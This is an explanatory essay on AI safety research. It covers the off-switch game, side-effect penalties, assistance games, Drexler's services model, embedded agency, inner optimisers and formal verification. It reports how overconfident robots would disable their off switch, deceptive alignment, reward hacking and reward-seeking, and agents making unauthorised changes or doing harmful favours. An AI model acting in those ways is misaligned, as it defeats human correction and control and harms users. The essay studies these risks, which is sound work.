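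Teaching seems to matter more in richer settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learns from a demonstration which parts of a map are valuable. A demonstrator who simply acted well went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while one who chose a path to teach the robot visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations.

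### Why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

Russell writes in his slides that a robot with a given objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would leave the switch alone. The robot in the paper is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

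Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U, so the robot can get max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0, without consulting the human. A rational human who knows U will let the robot act only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than max(E[U], 0). If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

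Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the bad outcome and allows the good one.

#### Human error

The theorem assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If e is higher, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

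The same calculation works for other beliefs. If the robot assigns probability p to its action being good, where p is at least one half, waiting is better only when the human's error rate e is below 1 − p. The robot defers as long as it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In their own model, errors do less harm than with a constant e, because the human errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

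#### Wrong or excessive confidence

A wrong prior is more worrying, because p is only the robot's estimate. Suppose the true probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot is 99% sure that its action is good. It will then bypass anyone it expects to err more than 1% of the time. Bypassing a human who errs 5% of the time would give it 2 on average, compared with 5.5 for waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers must represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This goal is reasonable, but it doesn't give designers a way to check whether they have reached it.

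A robot that is certain its action is good has no reason to defer to a human who might be wrong, and a robot that keeps learning might become that certain. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is not fully rational.

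One reply is that a robot that is certain of people's preferences, and right about them, will do what people want anyway. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may still know some fact about the world that the robot lacks. The main danger is a robot that is certain and wrong. If its designers gave the human's actual preferences a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability.

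"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges another gap in its model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

Russell's slides follow the off-switch theorem with the claim that the robot is "provably beneficial". The proof holds for people and robots as the model describes them, but the slides note that real people differ from the model because they are inconsistent and emotional, and their preferences adapt to circumstances. The slides also suggest ignoring preferences such as sadism and envy. That seems sensible, but it is an exception to the first principle, and someone has to decide how far it extends.

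### What counts as leaving things alone?

A robot this uncertain can still be useful, as Russell's slides illustrate with an instruction to fetch coffee. The instruction suggests that the human values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have assumed. The robot may not know how the human values everything else in the house, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves everything else unchanged. Doing so is usually good, because people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves. For example, an intact vase on a table is some evidence that somebody wants it there.

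To follow this advice, a robot needs to measure how much it has changed its surroundings, which was Krakovna's subject at the workshop. Krakovna's *Measuring side effects* counts breaking a vase while delivering a box as a side effect, but not breaking eggs for an omelette, because an omelette requires it. The agent maximises its reward minus β times a penalty for disruption. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking the eggs does not outweigh the reward for the omelette.

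The slides list four properties that the penalty should have:

- It is general, so it does not depend on a particular task or environment.
- It is granular, so more disruption brings a higher penalty.
- It creates no incentive to interfere with events the agent did not cause, such as a person eating food.
- It creates no incentive to offset, which means undoing the result of the task. Krueger's example is an agent that fetches a notebook from the rain and then pours water on it, because the notebook would otherwise have got wet.

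Whether a penalty has the last two properties depends mostly on its baseline, the state with which it compares the present.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Incentive it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interfering, to stop changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing from the start | Offsetting, to return to what would have happened |
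| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Neither, but the designer must model delayed effects |

#### Relative reachability

The penalty also needs a way to measure the distance from the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the options that the agent has lost:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

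Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it gets smaller as the number of steps required grows.

A room with one vase and two places where a robot can stand has four states, since the vase can be intact or broken. A robot that walks round the vase can still reach all four, so its penalty is 0. A robot that breaks the vase can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so its penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

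With two vases there are eight states, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability does better, but if this example had more vases, each one broken would add half as much penalty as the one before, and the tenth would add only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which might help, but the agent would then have to learn what people value.

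#### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in three small grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. In the second, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent has an unrelated task. In the third, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The results below are for discounted relative reachability.

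| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable |
| Sushi | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Saves the vase |

The older measure failed in the box world with every baseline. An agent with no penalty also failed there, but it did well in the sushi and vase worlds, which test for harm that the penalty itself might cause.

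A fourth test gave the agent a chance to disable an off switch. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only lost options, as in the formula above, led the agent to disable it, so an agent that avoids side effects by this measure won't necessarily defer to people. Penalties that counted any change in the agent's options did not lead it to disable the switch, but they can also discourage useful changes.

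#### Krakovna's open questions

In her slides, Krakovna asks how to define inaction outside toy environments, and whether the stepwise baseline can work when doing nothing is harmful. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a penalty that compares outcomes with the crash would ignore coffee spilled in the car. Calculating the penalty exactly is also impractical beyond grid worlds, since it requires comparing every pair of states and using a simulator to predict the effects of inaction.

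She also asks whether such a measure is useful, or whether agents can instead learn to avoid side effects from human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, because it is hard to know how far an agent will generalise from the corrections people give it. They also thought that combining the two would reduce the amount of feedback needed.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said she had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline. She gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes the new baseline, so the penalty discourages the agent from closing it. Some offsetting, such as closing the door, is good, but she had no satisfactory baseline that allowed only the good kind. She also doubted that a useful measure could ignore human values entirely. She still thought that a separate penalty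 might make an agent's objective easier to understand, and that the research had clarified ideas such as interference.

### Both ideas in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers could solve only tiny versions of CIRL, now usually called assistance games, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans.

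A standard reinforcement learning method failed, apparently because the assistant's early guesses about the plan were usually wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone corrected it by removing a misplaced block, the assistant could remove others like it, as an AI following Russell's principles should.

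This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but the study measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The assistant also depends on a model of how people act, which the team built from 18 sessions with five people, and a wrong model could cause the same trouble as a wrong prior.

There are also limits to what can be computed efficiently. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that guarantee about 63% of the best achievable value in the long run in a repeated version of the game. It proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problem that most experts think are different, are the same. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves exactly those games in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty,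 and describes general planning as still too slow to do while the robot is working.

Side effects have become a practical problem for AI agents that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions made unauthorised changes more likely, but such changes also occurred in 8.4% of runs on traps with clear instructions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes the task but causes harm, and warns that a finished task may reassure users that nothing went wrong.

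These results suggest that Krakovna's question is still relevant even though human feedback is now a standard part of training. However, the office benchmark defines a side effect by what the user authorised, not by which states remain reachable. This definition removes the need for a value-free measure, but it is less general because somebody has to set the limits for each task.

Explicit penalties still help to some extent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that grant each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the risky favours, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The size of a penalty has also long been difficult to choose. In 2021, Krakovna suggested starting with a high penalty weight, β, and lowering it until the agent did something useful. *Calibrating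 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use, and guarantees limits on how often violations occur.

An agent could also avoid some of this damage by asking what the user meant. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the training methods taught small agents to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. Assistance games are supposed to reward such questions, because the assistant's payoff depends on a goal it doesn't yet know. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to train language models with assistance games, in which one model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant achieved the hidden goal, but they leave the experiment to future work.

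## What form would AGI take, and what could be proved about it?

CIRL, the off-switch game and side-effect penalties all involve one robot that chooses its actions to reach a goal. Drexler doubts that AGI has to look like this. In his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, AI would become able to do every task people want done without anyone building a single general agent with lasting goals of its own.

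### Drexler's case for services

Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, sets out the argument as a series of short questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development (R&D), and they perform tasks, or provide services. R&D also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over. This speeds up AI progress, which allows more of R&D to be automated. Eventually people could have a new service developed for any task. Drexler counts this ability as general intelligence, and it belongs to the whole development process, so no single product needs to have it.

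*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler's long report on the same ideas, uses translation as its main example. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it returns the translated text. Training for quality and efficiency would push it to spend all its computation on the translation, so a system can have deep knowledge of the world without making plans for the world.

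Curing cancer is a harder case. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system with this goal might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that developers would have no natural reason to train one system to handle all of cancer research as a single job. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and compare proposals. Regulators, doctors and patients would still have a say, because the law already requires oversight.

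Drexler's slides compare the two pictures of AGI point by point:

| | AGI as an agent | AGI as services |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate agents | A network of services |
| Standard for judging actions | One utility function, which scores every outcome in the world | The objective of the task at hand |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More focus and better results |
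| Self-improvement | The agent improves itself | AI automates AI research |
| Takeoff, the rise to far beyond human ability | Abrupt, driven by the agent | Managed, but possibly swift |

Drexler calls the framework mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, so it could be wrong as a forecast and still be good advice. He concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent. Services that can build anything can also build dangerous agents, and Drexler expects somebody to do so unless others actively prevent it. He mainly hopes that by then people will already have very capable AI services for advice and security.

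### Ngo's objections

Ngo had discussed CAIS with Drexler several times over the preceding months. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 12 January 2019) agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. Ngo doubts that services would remain the best way to organise AI after that, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

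Drexler wrote the sections of his report between 2016 and 2018, so they are not replies to Ngo's post, but several address the same points.

Ngo's main objection is that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post. An AI might still consist of modules, but training can find better modules than people can design, and people may not know what each one does. Ngo adds that if such modules counted as services, the lobes of the human brain would too.

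The report's answer is partly a matter of definition. Comprehensive services include coordinating all the other services, so CAIS covers anything a unified agent could do. Drexler also argues that developers build broad systems by combining components they already have, such as vision and planning in a self-driving car, rather than by dividing up a unified mind. Ngo disputes that such a combination would perform as well as a system trained as a whole, and neither point shows that it would.

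He also expected developers to favour unification because it would be more efficient. People use the same mental faculties for most of their work, and if many services needed similar faculties, building them once would take less work. He seems to have been right on this point, as developers now train general models and use them for very different jobs. In the experiments on debate and research judgement, for instance, models from the Claude Opus series argued about mirror life and wrote AI safety research proposals.

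Another objection is that a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The AI systems might then merge into one that makes all the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler nevertheless thinks leaders will face little pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. Speed matters in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but quality matters more in long-term planning, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Even under time pressure, a leader could choose from a short list. He expects leaders to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them. That exception seems large in business, where owners can replace a chief executive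 who adds nothing. And a leader who cannot tell good options from bad ones has little real authority.

Ngo was less sure of his last argument, that researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services come first. He thought agents were more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it is easier to remove a given amount of risk where there is more of it. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. The argument depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is, and neither man had a way to measure that.

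### Agents inside the world they reason about

Garrabrant's subject is in a sense more basic than this dispute, because the usual theory of agents does not describe anything that could physically exist. Krueger's summary of the talk describes reinforcement learning as a "leaky abstraction" because it assumes that an agent and its environment interact only through a well-defined interface.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change.

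Alexei has a precise mathematical counterpart in AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer program can do AIXI's calculation, so AIXI could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

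There is no comparable theory for Emmy, who differs from Alexei in four ways:

- She has no clean input and output channels. If the world contains an exact copy of her, for example, it is unclear whether her choice controls one body or two.
- She is smaller than the world. She can't store a complete and accurate model of it, so the standard method of listing every possible world and ruling out the wrong ones is not available to her.
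- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and needs some assurance that the improved version will keep her goals.
- She is made of the same parts as her surroundings. Some of those parts could work against her, such as a subsystem that she creates to make money and that cares about nothing else.

#### The five-and-ten problem

One of the paper's puzzles shows how an agent's knowledge of its own program can make it get a trivial decision wrong. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. An agent with enough time to search will always take the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

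The trouble comes from the sentence P, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because logic treats an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can work this out from its own program.
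4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, says that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. The agent therefore proves P and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because of a prediction that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its situation often doesn't help, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Forcing it to try each action occasionally at random works better, but the results can mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, might get away with it, but someone known to steal would never get the job.

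Demski and Garrabrant take the puzzle as a sign that nobody can yet say exactly what it means for a physical system to consider an action it will not take. They are not worried that a real machine will pass up $10. The missing definition is a good reason to study the subject, but it doesn't change what the developer of a trained system should do.

### Would AGI optimise a single long-term goal?

In a half-hour session moderated by Krueger, Shah, Eckersley and Salamon debated the question that divides Drexler from his critics. According to Krueger's summary, they were to assume that AI would arrive within several decades and that there was a consensus "in this room and similar rooms" that it is unwise, for now, to build AGI as an optimiser. They debated whether there would still be a serious chance of ending up with AGI systems that optimise for a single long-term goal.

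The summary gives three highlights and does not attribute any of them to a speaker:

- There was extensive discussion of "inner optimizers".
- Are there economic incentives to build AGIs that optimise long-term goals?
- Could respect for other agents' autonomy be an alternative to optimisation?

The premise rules out the simplest route to such a system, which is for cautious researchers to build one on purpose. The first two highlights correspond to the two remaining routes. Researchers might produce an optimiser by accident, or somebody outside those rooms might want one. Ngo's company that maximises shareholder value is an example of the second route. Drexler likewise says that people may well build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and he considers this a particularly difficult problem.

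#### Inner optimisers

The accidental route is possible because training searches a huge range of possible programs and keeps what scores well. One of these programs might itself search for ways to reach a goal, which would make it an inner optimiser. Its goal only has to produce good scores during training, so it may differ from the one the developers intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a well-known example of such a difference. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

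The formal account appeared later in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page had cited an earlier draft as "The Inner Alignment Problem". The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A learned optimiser is called a mesa-optimiser, and inner alignment is the problem of making its objective, the mesa-objective, match the base objective of the training process.

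On this definition, the coin agent may not be an inner optimiser, because running to the right could be a simple habit. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to keep its goal from being changed. An inner optimiser doesn't need a long-term goal, but a deceptive one does, because only a system that cares about what happens after the current task has a reason to protect its goal in this way.

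#### Reward-seeking and varied training

In 2019 nobody could say which kinds of training would produce such goals. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

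For example, if developers spread the same number of attempts over 100 games instead of one, a trick that works in a single game helps in only 1% of the attempts, while working out what the grader will reward can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety in the training makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. The variety required follows roughly a power law in its initial rarity.

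A trait can also spread without being useful. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common when it goes together with success, whether or not it causes the success. For instance, if a model's correct answers happened to be its most flattering, rewarding correctness would increase flattery. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in the language models they trained.

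This work and the tests on o3, in which reward-seeking increased during training, make the accidental route more plausible. But a reward-seeker differs from what the 2019 prompt described. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker seeks only the reward for its current actions, so different copies of the model generally don't share a goal. Redwood considers such systems easier to defend against than ones with hidden long-term aims, though it still expects enormous risks if they become wildly superhuman.

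Reward-seeking is also hard to notice. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. The circling boat hacked its reward without knowing what a reward is, whereas a reward-seeking model may do exactly what its developers want because it expects a grader to catch any cheating.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce it either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Less varied training could explain the result, but so could many other differences between the two models.

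#### Agents and teams of agents

Leading models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This fits neither side's picture very well. Teams divide work much like Drexler's network of services, and they usually stop when the task is done. But their members are often copies of one general model, which is closer to what Ngo expected.

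For safety, Drexler relied on diverse, independent systems to check each other's work, but copies of the same system are likely to share blind spots. He was right to ask for more study of how services behave together, because agents can do each other harmful favours, as *The Helpful Agent Problem* shows.

The use of agents also shows that there are real economic incentives to build systems that act over long periods, but not that these systems have long-term goals. An agent can work on an assignment for a week and have no further goals once it is finished.

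### What a proof can cover

Whatever form AGI takes, it will run on ordinary computers, and people can prove things about those. Formal verification checks a mathematical model of a system against a written specification. In his talk, *Verification / Security / Containment*, Ramana Kumar (2019) shows two gaps that such a proof doesn't cover.

The specification gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of words and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always prints nothing satisfies that specification. The specification also has to say that the output contains exactly the words in the input.

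The modelling gap is the difference between the mathematical model and the real machine. For instance, a proof about a program's source code does not rule out errors caused by a faulty compiler or processor.

#### From a sorting program to a processor

Kumar's slides describe how he and his collaborators narrowed the modelling gap, using a program that sorts words. Given "words of a random list", it should return "a list of random words". The chain has five levels:

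1. The formal specification says that the output is the input's words in sorted order.
2. An executable specification says how to do the sorting, in the language of logic. To insert a word into a sorted list, the program compares it with the first word there. If the new word comes earlier, it goes in front, and otherwise the program moves on to the rest of the list.
3. An automatic tool turns this into source code in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proves that the two agree.
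4. The compiler turns the source code into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour.
5. The machine code runs on Silver, a simple processor that the researchers designed in logic and also verified.

Each proof shows that a lower level does only what the level above allows. If S is the set of behaviours the specification allows, C the set the source code can produce and M the set the machine code can produce, the proofs show that C ⊆ S and M ⊆ C, so M ⊆ S. A further proof extends this to the processor. The final theorem connects the specification directly to the hardware design, so nobody has to trust the programmer, the compiler or the processor's designers.

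People still have to trust the external memory, the formal requirements, and the commercial tools that turn the processor's design into a working circuit. The researchers also ran a general-purpose compiler on the verified processor to show that the method scales beyond sorting. Kumar concludes that verifying complex systems is feasible if they are well specified and the hardware works as described, but adds that this is very far from how people usually develop software.

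He also thought verified software could help contain AI systems, during experiments or as a fallback, but he did not consider containment a complete solution to the control problem.

#### Can AI write the proofs?

Kumar's slides end with open questions, including whether AI could help to verify computer systems. AI has since become very good at the mathematical part of this work. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Verifying software takes the same kind of formal reasoning, so a shortage of people who can write such proofs may soon no longer be the main obstacle to verification.

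The specification gap is a separate problem, because safe behaviour has no agreed formal statement to prove. A theorem that an AI system never harms anyone would need a definition of harm and a model of how the system's outputs affect people. Russell's "provably beneficial" robot faces the same difficulty with its model of people. AlphaProof did not face it, because an Olympiad problem has an agreed meaning, which people translated into Lean before AlphaProof started work. Lean only had to check that the proof established the translated statement.

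Kumar also asks how to verify systems that learn, and what to do when there is no formal specification. Researchers can state and sometimes prove narrow properties of a trained network, for example that small changes to an image will not change the label the network gives it. Krueger's summary mentions such work and includes the question, "can we specify the right problems?"

AI might also help write specifications, as Kumar suggests. A person would then have to decide whether the specification expresses what they want. It would probably be much shorter than the proof and so easier to read, but the mistake in the faulty one-sentence specification for sorting words is still easy to miss.
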